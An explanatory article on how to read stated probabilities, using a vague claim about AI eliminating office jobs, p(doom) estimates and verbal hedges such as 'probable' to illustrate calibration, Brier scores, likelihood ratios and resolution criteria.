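# Interpreting stated probabilities and asking for the evidence behind them

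## What a stated probability means and how it can be checked

A stated probability is a number, usually a percentage, that a speaker gives to show how sure they are that a claim is true. Weather forecasters were experimenting with such numbers by 1920, and people now give them for elections, wars and the course of technology.

A commenter writes under a news article, "AI will wipe out a lot of office jobs in the next few years, 80%." The commenter has said how sure they are, but not exactly what they are claiming or on what grounds. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) describes forecasting tournaments as contests in which people must attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined time frames, so that someone can keep score. The comment has an explicit probability but no well-defined outcome or time frame, since "wipe out", "a lot" and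 "the next few years" could each mean several things. Suppose for now that the commenter has settled on a version that will turn out plainly true or false, and call it the jobs claim. What does the 80% mean then, and how could anyone check whether it was a good number?

### Credence and frequency

On the usual interpretation, a stated probability expresses the speaker's credence, which is their degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Credence is often called subjective probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes it from two other meanings of "probability". One is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. The other is a physical feature of a system, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay. Credence can differ from both. For example, a speaker may be 80% sure of a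 claim when their evidence supports much less confidence. Whether the speaker owes the listener that evidence is disputed.

Credence also applies to questions whose answers are already fixed. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes flipping a coin, peeking at it, covering it and asking someone for their probability of heads. Most people hesitate, then still say "50–50". No randomness remains at that point, so the number describes only the other person's ignorance.

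Philosophers have long linked credence to betting. For the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, a person's credence in a claim is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with 80% credence would price the bet at 80 cents. Real bets measure credence imperfectly, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one and because people sometimes bet to mislead. Later versions therefore use only the price the person considers fair or, as in Andrew Critch's essay *Credence*, which of two bets the person would rather hold.

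The betting account shows why a credence in one claim constrains the credence in its opposite. If the commenter is 80% sure of the jobs claim and also 30% sure that it will fail, they would pay 80 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true and 30 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet will win, so the commenter spends $1.10 to get $1 back and loses ten cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability. Saying 80% for the claim thus commits the speaker to 20% against it. This requirement is easy to meet, though. Even a man who is 99.9% sure that he can fly off his roof (the example is Spiegelhalter's) meets it if he gives 0.1% to the alternative.

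The frequency view ties probability more closely to observable facts, but it applies to fewer questions. It defines a probability as the proportion of cases in which something happens over a long series of trials. A fair die has a one-in-six probability of landing on six because about a sixth of a long run of throws do so. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, an address of 1940, the mathematician Richard von Mises held that an event has a probability only as a member of a well-defined sequence, such as a large group of healthy forty-year-old men, some of whom will die before their next birthday. He refused to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth, since that question belongs to no series of repeated observations. He accepted the everyday use of "probable", as a physicist accepts the everyday use of "energy", but thought the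 mathematical theory did not cover it.

Like the Napoleon example, the jobs claim concerns something that can happen only once, so on the frequency view it has no probability. Different series, such as past waves of office automation or past predictions of mass unemployment, would give different proportions, and the frequency view does not determine which series is the right one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose probability of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Such proportions are often excellent evidence, and a sensible commenter would look them up before settling on 80%, but the figure would still be the commenter's judgement of what that evidence supports.

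Spiegelhalter goes further and argues that, outside a few settings such as dice, lottery balls and the behaviour of gas molecules, forecasters are not estimating a "true" probability that exists somewhere. Nobody can check a stated probability of rain against a measurement, as they can check a temperature forecast with a thermometer. He takes his title from de Finetti's line that "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects that readers keep misunderstanding the line, and that de Finetti denied only that probability is an objective property of the world. On either view, the 80% in the jobs claim expresses an opinion, and the reader cannot check it against a hidden correct figure.

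### Calibration

A reader can still check it against other opinions from the same person. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) quotes two explanations that the UK Met Office used to give for an 80% chance of rain. The first is that it rains on about 80% of days with weather conditions like tomorrow's. The second is that it rains on about 80% of the days for which the Met Office announced 80%. The first requires deciding which days are "like tomorrow", which brings back the reference class problem. The second groups days only by the probability the forecaster gave, so the same method works for events that happen only once, such as those of the next few years. A reader can collect the other claims to which the commenter gave 80% and check whether about 80% of them came true.

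Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. Suppose the commenter has given 80% to the jobs claim and to nine others about elections, mergers and football. If eight of the ten come true, the match is exact. The claims can be about unrelated subjects, as long as the commenter was equally confident in each.

A single outcome can therefore refute a forecast of 0% or 100%, but not one of 80%. If the jobs claim turns out false, it may be one of the two in ten such claims that a calibrated speaker expects to be false. People often miss this. A week before the 2012 American presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Mitt Romney a one-in-four chance, and a columnist wrote that if Romney won, it would be hard to see how anyone could go on trusting Silver. Knight Science Journalism called this kind of criticism a profound misunderstanding of Silver's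 work. Events with a one-in-four chance should happen about a quarter of the time, and a forecaster whose one-in-four events never happened over many forecasts would be poorly calibrated. A true outcome doesn't confirm the number either. If the office jobs do go, commenters who had said 55% or 99% were also on the right side.

Ten claims provide only a weak check on a speaker's calibration. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the most likely result is eight true, but that happens only about 30% of the time. A calibrated speaker will see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time. Statisticians therefore compare a record with the range that chance alone would produce. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies and draws a band that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated forecaster would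 generate. Only a curve that leaves the band suggests miscalibration. Even dozens of questions may not be enough. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, a study of a public forecasting platform, used 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and could not establish either that the platform's forecasts were badly calibrated or that they were perfectly calibrated.

Longer records can show errors of very different sizes. *Classifier Calibration* reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. In the band from 40% to 49%, rain fell in 8 of 15 cases, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) gives a table of 85 forecasts with a larger error. In its highest band, from 80% to 100%, rain followed no more than half the time. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, concluded that the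 forecaster should adjust his scale.

*On Individual Risk* (2014), by the statistician Philip Dawid, treats calibration over a long sequence as a minimal "sanity check". Dawid argues that a forecaster's own probabilities imply, with practical certainty, that the forecasts will pass, so failing discredits the whole set. Passing proves much less, because a forecaster in a town where it rains on three days in ten can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every morning without looking at the sky.

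### The Brier score

Brier's paper offered a measure that is harder for such a forecaster to do well on. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the claim comes true and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. The calibrated commenter with eight true claims out of ten averages (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16.

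A speaker might exaggerate to try to get a better score. The table shows how a speaker scores when their claims come true 80% of the time but they state a different probability.

| Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false | Average when 80% come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
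| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The average score is lowest at 80%. In general, if claims come true with frequency *p* and the speaker says *q*, the average is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so any gap between *q* and *p* raises the average by the square of the gap. Speakers therefore expect their lowest average score when they state their real credence, and have no reason to exaggerate or understate it. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". An overconfident speaker whose 80% claims come true only half the time averages 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

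Besides calibration, the score rewards separating safer claims from riskier ones. Suppose sixteen of twenty claims come true. One speaker gives 80% to all of them and averages 0.16. Another gives 90% to ten, of which nine come true, and 70% to the other ten, of which seven come true. Both speakers are calibrated, but the second averages 0.15, which is better because lower scores are better. The gain is small because the sorting only partly separated the true claims from the false ones. A speaker who gave 100% to the sixteen true claims and 0% to the four false ones would score zero.

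Speakers have an incentive to state their probabilities honestly only if they care about their average score. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025) describes leading his department's football prediction tournament with a few games to go. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. Players in second or third place have the opposite incentive, to gamble on extreme probabilities, because only first place wins. A commenter who wants attention more than accuracy has much the same incentive as those players.

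MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments whose events occur at different rates. For example, a forecaster with no skill who states the local frequency of rain every day averages 0.25 where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. The second average looks far better but reflects no more knowledge. Scoring conventions also differ. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the scores (a forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if it rains and 1.28 if it doesn't), and MacKay reverses the sign so that higher is better.

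### Odds and likelihood ratios

Calibration and the Brier score can be calculated only once outcomes are known. Before then, a credence should change as evidence comes in. Under the standard rule, called conditioning, a person who learns new evidence should make their new credence in a claim equal to their old credence in the claim given that evidence.

Suppose the commenter began at 50% on the jobs claim and then read a survey in which many large employers said they planned to cut office staff. Suppose also that the commenter thinks such a result had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false. Before reading the survey, the commenter gave a probability of 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 to the claim being true and such a result appearing, and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the claim being false and such a result appearing. Only those two possibilities remain now that the result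 has appeared, so the commenter's probability that the claim is true becomes 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.075), or 80%.

Odds make this calculation quicker. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, so 1 to 1 becomes 4 to 1. A reader who started at 20%, or 1 to 4, and gave the survey the same weight would arrive at 1 to 1, or 50%, and would still disagree with someone who started at 50% and arrived at 80%.

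A listener can use the same arithmetic to work out how much one failed forecast should count against a speaker. Suppose the listener thinks the commenter is equally likely to be calibrated, so that 80% of their "80%" claims come true, or overconfident, so that only half do. The jobs claim then fails. A failure has a 50% chance if the commenter is overconfident and a 20% chance if they are calibrated, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The listener's credence in overconfidence should therefore rise from 50% to about 71%, a meaningful increase but far from proof. If five of the commenter's ten claims had failed, and the claims were independent, the ratio would be about 9, and the listener could be about 90% sure that the commenter was overconfident.

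## Working out what a vague claim says

The commenter originally said, "AI will wipe out a lot of office jobs in the next few years, 80%." The calculations so far assumed that the commenter had since settled on a version that would turn out clearly true or false. Speakers often don't clarify their claims this way, so the listener has to work out which claim the probability applies to.

### One number, several readings

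Suppose the words allow three readings, all about office employment at the end of 2030 compared with today. On the strict reading, it will be at least a fifth lower. On the middling reading, it will be at least a tenth lower, and on the loose reading it will simply be lower. Leave aside for now whether AI is the cause. Anna judges the three readings 30%, 60% and 95% likely to come true. When someone asks her for a single probability that "a lot of office jobs" will go, she also has to decide how well each reading fits the words. She gives the strict reading a weight of 0.2, the middling reading 0.5 and the loose reading 0.3, so her answer is

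0.2 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 64.5%.

Ben gives the three readings the same probabilities as Anna, but he thinks "wipe out" is a strong phrase. His weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so his answer is

0.6 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 45.5%.

Anna and Ben would agree on the price of a bet on any of the three readings, even though Anna seems to think the claim more likely true than false and Ben seems to think the opposite. They disagree only about what the claim means, so no evidence about the labour market would bring their numbers together.

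People can also state the same number while expecting different things. With Anna's probabilities and weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65, the commenter would arrive at about 80%. Another commenter, who had only the strict reading in mind and thought it 80% likely, would write the same comment. The difference would matter to an employer planning for 2030, because the first commenter sees only a 30% chance of losing a fifth of office jobs and the second sees an 80% chance.

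A speaker who never chose one reading of a vague claim may be averaging over the possible readings, as Anna does, using their own weights. If the speaker had one reading in mind, the number applies only to that reading, and the weights describe the listener's uncertainty about which one the speaker meant. The listener can resolve this uncertainty by asking the speaker a single question.

The problem gets worse if nobody chooses a reading until the results are in. If office employment falls by 12%, the middling and loose readings are true and the strict one is false. Anna's 64.5% then gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.645)² = 0.126 if a judge counts the claim as true, and 0.645² = 0.416 if not. A speaker who can pick the reading afterwards will be "right" if even the loose reading comes true, which has a 95% chance on Anna's figures. A critic with the same choice will concede only if the strict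 reading comes true, which has a 30% chance.

### What the jobs figures already settle

Some readings of the jobs claim can already be checked. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report figures from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now about 31.9 million, roughly 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 growth path.

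Someone who forecast in April 2023 that American office employment would be lower in late 2026 was therefore right. So was someone who forecast that it would fall behind its earlier trend, although that judgment assumes the 2005–2019 trend would otherwise have continued. Anyone who forecast the loss of a fifth of office jobs by now was wrong, since the loss of 700,000 jobs is only about 2% of the April 2023 total. A commenter writing today is predicting a change from the present level, so the past fall is only evidence about what comes next.

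The same figures show that "wipe out" is ambiguous. The researchers found that employers had never hired the missing workers, so those workers had not lost jobs. A reader who takes "wipe out" to mean layoffs would say that little of it has happened, while one who counts jobs that would otherwise exist would put the loss at 1.5 million.

The figures do not show whether AI is the cause. According to Irwin and Brown, the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, though the Burning Glass Institute subtitled the report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". Some evidence supports that subtitle. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed across the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption*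 (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI.

On the other side, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of actual AI use in each. Real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, but the study detected no effect on employment. The findings on the two sides are compatible, since an occupation can take on fewer graduates without shrinking much. Together they give good reason to think that AI has made it harder to start an office career, but much less reason to attribute the whole 1.5 million to it.

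### From a vague claim to a checkable question

A listener who wants a checkable claim can start by listing what the vague one could mean. The jobs claim leaves open which jobs count, in which country, how many must be lost, by when, compared with what, and how large a part AI must play. A survey by David Wark found that readers disagree even about how long "the next few years" lasts. A quick way to find the different meanings is to ask about borderline cases, such as whether a 4% fall would count, or whether it would count if the work moved to India or if everyone kept their jobs at half the pay.

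Published forecasts sometimes supply a specific version of a vague claim. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covers three levels of disruption that the AI company Anthropic outlined for the American job market. Its full headline gives a share of jobs and a period of four years, which is far more definite than "a lot" of jobs in "the next few years". However, "could" means only that the loss is possible, not that anyone expects it.

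The next step is to test whether each reading is precise enough. The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed imagining a clairvoyant who knows every past and future fact, including every figure anyone will ever publish, but who refuses to make judgement calls. A question passes Howard's clairvoyance test if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI wipe out a lot of office jobs?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how many is a lot. "Will US office employment be at least 10% lower in December 2030 than in December 2026?" is more precise, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask who counts as an office worker and whose figures to use.

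Two honest forecasters could cite respectable sources and still reach opposite verdicts. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) describes finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services as losing jobs since late 2022. Revelio Labs' *RPLS Jobs Report* for November 2025 described white-collar jobs as "remaining relatively strong" while blue-collar work suffered. The two cover different periods and use different data. People may also distrust a source because of who supports it. Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports that the partners of RAISE US include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Forecasters can avoid such disputes by agreeing on a government data series before they state any probabilities.

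Resolution criteria put such agreements in writing. They are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. For the middling reading they might run as follows:

> The answer is yes if seasonally adjusted employment in finance and insurance, information, and professional and business services is at least 10% lower in December 2030 than in December 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published estimate for each month. If the bureau no longer publishes comparable figures, the question is void.

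The clairvoyant could answer this by looking up a few numbers. The rules use first estimates because the bureau revises its figures, and a revision could change a fall of 10.1% to 9.9%.

Criteria for AI's role are harder to write, because even a clairvoyant who knew everything that will happen might not know what would have happened without AI. The forecasters can leave AI's role out of the question, or name judges, such as a panel of labour economists, and forecast their verdict.

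A forecast of how experts will judge an outcome can be misread as the probability of that outcome. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer, among other things. Because reality might match only some of these details, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would eventually pick that scenario as the closest match. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticized the framing of the question and the results. According to a later comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed its report to give the expected share of panelists.

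The share of a panel expected to pick a scenario can differ widely from the probability that most of the panel will pick it. One expert might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will pick it and a 77% chance that no one will. Both would answer 23% when asked for the expected share, but the first gives a majority for the rapid scenario no chance and the second gives it a 23% chance.

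The last step is to check that the precise question still covers what mattered in the vague one. The bureau's category of professional and business services includes janitors and security guards, whom few people would call office workers, and the criteria leave out accountants who work for hospitals. The criteria also leave out pay, so if Edlich and Slok are right that AI has so far held down wages rather than headcounts, the answer could be "no" even if office workers became much worse off. A student deciding whether to train as an accountant would learn more from a question about entry-level hiring.

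Carelessly replacing a vague claim with a precise one can change the answer considerably. Suppose the student fears a collapse in entry-level hiring, and the commenter gives a 40% chance to the 10% fall in total employment. The commenter thinks a hiring collapse is 90% likely if employment falls that far and 40% likely if it doesn't. The probability of a hiring collapse is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. If the student took the 40% for total employment, which is easier to check, as the chance of a hiring collapse, they would underestimate the danger by a third. The usual remedy is to ask several precise questions, such as ones about total jobs, entry-level postings and wages, and to relate the answers to the original worry.

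### What probability a vague claim can have

Many conversations end before anyone writes criteria, so the probability still applies to the vague claim. Philosophers disagree about what that probability could mean. Their theories differ over borderline cases, such as a 4% fall in office employment, which is a lot of jobs by some standards but not others. Anna's probabilities divide the future into four outcomes, each of which makes some of her readings of the claim true.

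| Office employment at the end of 2030 | Anna's probability | Total weight of the readings that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Down by a fifth or more | 30% | 1.0 |
| Down by at least a tenth but less than a fifth | 30% | 0.8 |
| Down by less than a tenth | 35% | 0.3 |
| Not down | 5% | 0 |

Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists hold that "a lot" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, so there is an exact smallest number of lost jobs that counts as a lot. On this view, the jobs claim is either true or false, Anna's weights express her uncertainty about where the boundary lies, and her 64.5% is an ordinary credence. But it's hard to see how people's loose use of "a lot" could fix such an exact boundary.

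Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, don't assume a hidden boundary. They hold that a vague claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On this theory, Anna gives a 30% probability to the claim being true, 5% to its being false and 65% to its being neither. The probabilities of truth and falsity therefore no longer add up to 100%, and a bet on the claim must specify what happens if it is neither. If the bettors get their money back in that case, the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 cents. The same forecast can thus yield 30%, 64.5% or 86%, depending on how one treats the borderline cases.

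Other philosophers say that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for plainly false to 1 for plainly true. If the last column of the table gives these degrees, the claim's expected degree of truth is 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.645, which matches the mixture. But this number combines uncertainty about the future with how well the words fit. Someone certain that office employment would fall by exactly 15% could say "80%", meaning that the claim will be 0.8 true.

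The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to the idea that good reasoning consists of assigning credences to claims that are each either true or false, because most claims in ordinary language are true in some senses and false in others. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it seems to imply that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which would rule out mountains. A credence in the sentence isn't enough to work out which of its implications to trust. Ngo proposes that people reason with whole models, such as a spherical model of the Earth, and ask how closely and for what purposes each one fits. Ngo still finds credences useful for bets and prediction markets, where the possible answers are clear.

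One critic replied that Ngo had mistaken ambiguity for partial truth. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, the listener wants to know the margin of error in metres, not a degree of truth. The critic also argued that a person can treat the meaning of a sentence as one more unknown and give each possible meaning a probability, as Anna's weights do. Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend has never considered whether "extinct" covers people who have uploaded their minds to computers, or descendants who have engineered themselves into a new species, there may be no fact about what the friend meant. The critic accepted that some uncertainty about meaning might remain even for someone who knew every physical fact, but saw no harm in that, since probability theory allows unknowns that no observation would settle. Another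 participant defended degrees of truth because they at least preserve order, so that anyone who calls Jeff bald must also call Sid bald if Sid has less hair.

The critic's reply makes Anna's sum legitimate, but nobody can check whether her 64.5% claims come true 64.5% of the time unless some fact or agreed rule decides which reading was right. Ngo's example also shows that the weights may not exist until someone asks about a particular case. A listener is therefore better off asking the speaker how probable the claim is under each reading than asking for one number with the weights built in.

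### "p(doom)"

People who debate the dangers of AI often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists values from 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. These values may not be comparable, because "doom" may mean extinction, a permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. The campaign group PauseAI warns that definitions differ in its own list and that many of the values have no time limit. According to its notes, one person's value is for an AI takeover, while Hinton's is for extinction within 30 years if AI goes unregulated.

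In 2023, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to clear up confusion about his view by answering several versions of the question. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his figures, in which "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| An AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
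| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% adds together the 22% for a takeover, 9% for most humans dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. It is the closest of the three to the "about 50%" in the list, but reading that entry as the probability that AI will kill everyone would be badly misleading. Even the 20% covers futures in which many people survive, because Christiano said that by "most" he meant more than half. He also said that his numbers change from day to day, which makes his credence vague but not the claim. Some borderline cases remain. One reader asked about a thousand-year dictatorship followed by a good future, which is hardly a good outcome but isn't irreversible either.

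Changing the event can also change how far groups appear to disagree. In the 80,000 Hours interview *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger described a 2022 tournament of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, six times the superforecasters' 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts gave 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%.

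Karger's follow-up project brought together 22 people who were either very concerned about AI or sceptical of the danger. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including a halving of the population along with a large drop in wellbeing, they gave 40% and 30% respectively. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, but Karger suspected that they pictured different things despite the careful definitions.

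The wording of a survey question can matter a lot, though its effect is often hard to separate from other influences. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. According to *Expert Opinion*, mean answers to seemingly similar questions in the AI Impacts survey ranged from 9% to 19.4%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard, who were asked a version of the 2023 question with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The paper lists the extra word as one likely reason for the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on AI risk, answered in ranges instead of exact numbers, and did so more than two years later, so nobody can tell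 how much of the difference came from the wording.

*A major flaw* describes a much larger gap in a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave a "1 in X" chance and were shown the probabilities of some other events as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Precise resolution criteria cannot prevent this kind of error, because the event and deadline were the same in both formats.

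Differences in wording don't account for the whole range of p(doom) values. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main arguments in AI safety, which suggests that some of them disagree about how likely the outcomes are, not only about what "doom" means. In March 2026, the platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Christiano's 20% for most humans dying covers a broader event and a different period, but the two forecasts would agree only if those differences had a very large effect.

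People can state a p(doom) clearly by naming the event and the time limit. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to a colleague's resignation by writing that people there believe AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Maxwell (2026) quotes the post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* and notes that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. On the natural reading, the event is the death of every human through AI, the deadline is September 2036, and the probability is above 10%. The clairvoyant would have few questions, though one might be whether a war in which AI played only a part would count.

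Retellings of the estimate made some of it vague again. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) could mean a more than 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than that it will. Maxwell's summary changes "more than 10%" to 10%, replaces the decade with "in the future" and adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. The added condition matters most, because if Hubinger had given 10% only for a world without proper safeguards, thought such a world 50% likely and seen no danger otherwise, his overall probability would have been 5%.

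## Reading hedging words and spoken percentages

Many speakers signal uncertainty with a hedge, a word or phrase such as "probably" or "may", instead of a number. If the commenter had written that AI will "probably" wipe out a lot of office jobs, readers would have had to work out the probability as well as the claim.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote in a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked over the wording, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was jolted, because he had taken the phrase to mean much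 lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. One had been thinking of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

The board members had agreed on the wording but not on the probability it expressed. No attack came, but that alone doesn't show how well the board did. The estimate's Brier score is 0.04 if the phrase meant 20%, 0.42 if it meant Kent's 65%, and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

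Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, set out to match the words to numbers. They first listed 11 phrases and gave each a probability, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could justify. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five grades.

| Kent's term | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
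| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent kept "possible" out of the table. He wanted analysts to use it only for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. They were never to strengthen or weaken it, as in "serious possibility" or "just possible". Kent admitted that ordinary speakers also use "possible" for a low probability, below 40%, 30% or 20%.

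Kent also saw a problem with doubled hedges such as "we believe it is likely." If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, the phrase would mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Kent thought that writers add "we believe" out of modesty, without meaning to change the odds, and that "likely" alone should express them. A listener can likewise interpret "I think it's likely" as "it's likely."

Kent called the colleagues who resisted the scheme "poets". One of them accused Kent of giving language a "bogus precision" through artificial definitions. The poets also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for cases where the evidence could not support "probably" but the writer still wanted to suggest some likelihood. Kent regarded that as fudging. Their strongest argument was that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's intended meaning. Kent agreed but added, "I am not reconciled;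 I deplore it." Kent gave up on printing the table in every estimate but kept pressing colleagues about their wording and won some converts.

### How people read the words

Later experiments measured what Kent had found informally. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies, published between 1967 and 2018, in which people assigned numbers to hedges. The studies had between 11 and 683 participants, with a median of 70. For the 35 expressions that at least four of the studies covered, the averages rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. A few stray answers can raise the average for "impossible" above zero, since nobody can answer below zero to offset them.

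Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined that meta-analysis with older studies to build a larger dictionary of 115 expressions. It puts "likely" at about 66%, "very likely" at 85% and "almost certain" at 92%.

These averages are a reasonable first guess, but interpretations vary a lot. For 29 of the 35 expressions, Vogel and colleagues found that the studies differed by more than chance would explain. They also cite an experiment in which individual readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. But each person tends to use the same word for about the same probability over time, so a listener who learns what a colleague means by "likely" can reuse the answer. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a review of medical research, also identified five terms that laypeople and health professionals read reliably.

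"Possible" is the hardest common hedge to read. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) takes its human benchmark from an older synthesis of 20 studies, in which people put "possible" at about 37% on average. But their answers clustered near zero and near 50%, so the average describes few of them. The clusters roughly fit a split between people who take "possible" to mean "not ruled out" and people who take it to mean "it could go either way".

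People also give the same hedging word a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, according to experiments reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). If a forecaster's "likely" could mean anything from 55% to 80%, knowing how often such events happen can help a listener choose a point within that range. But a forecaster who calls snow in October "likely" has presumably already allowed for its rarity, so a listener who lowers the forecast to 30% because such snow is rare counts that rarity twice.

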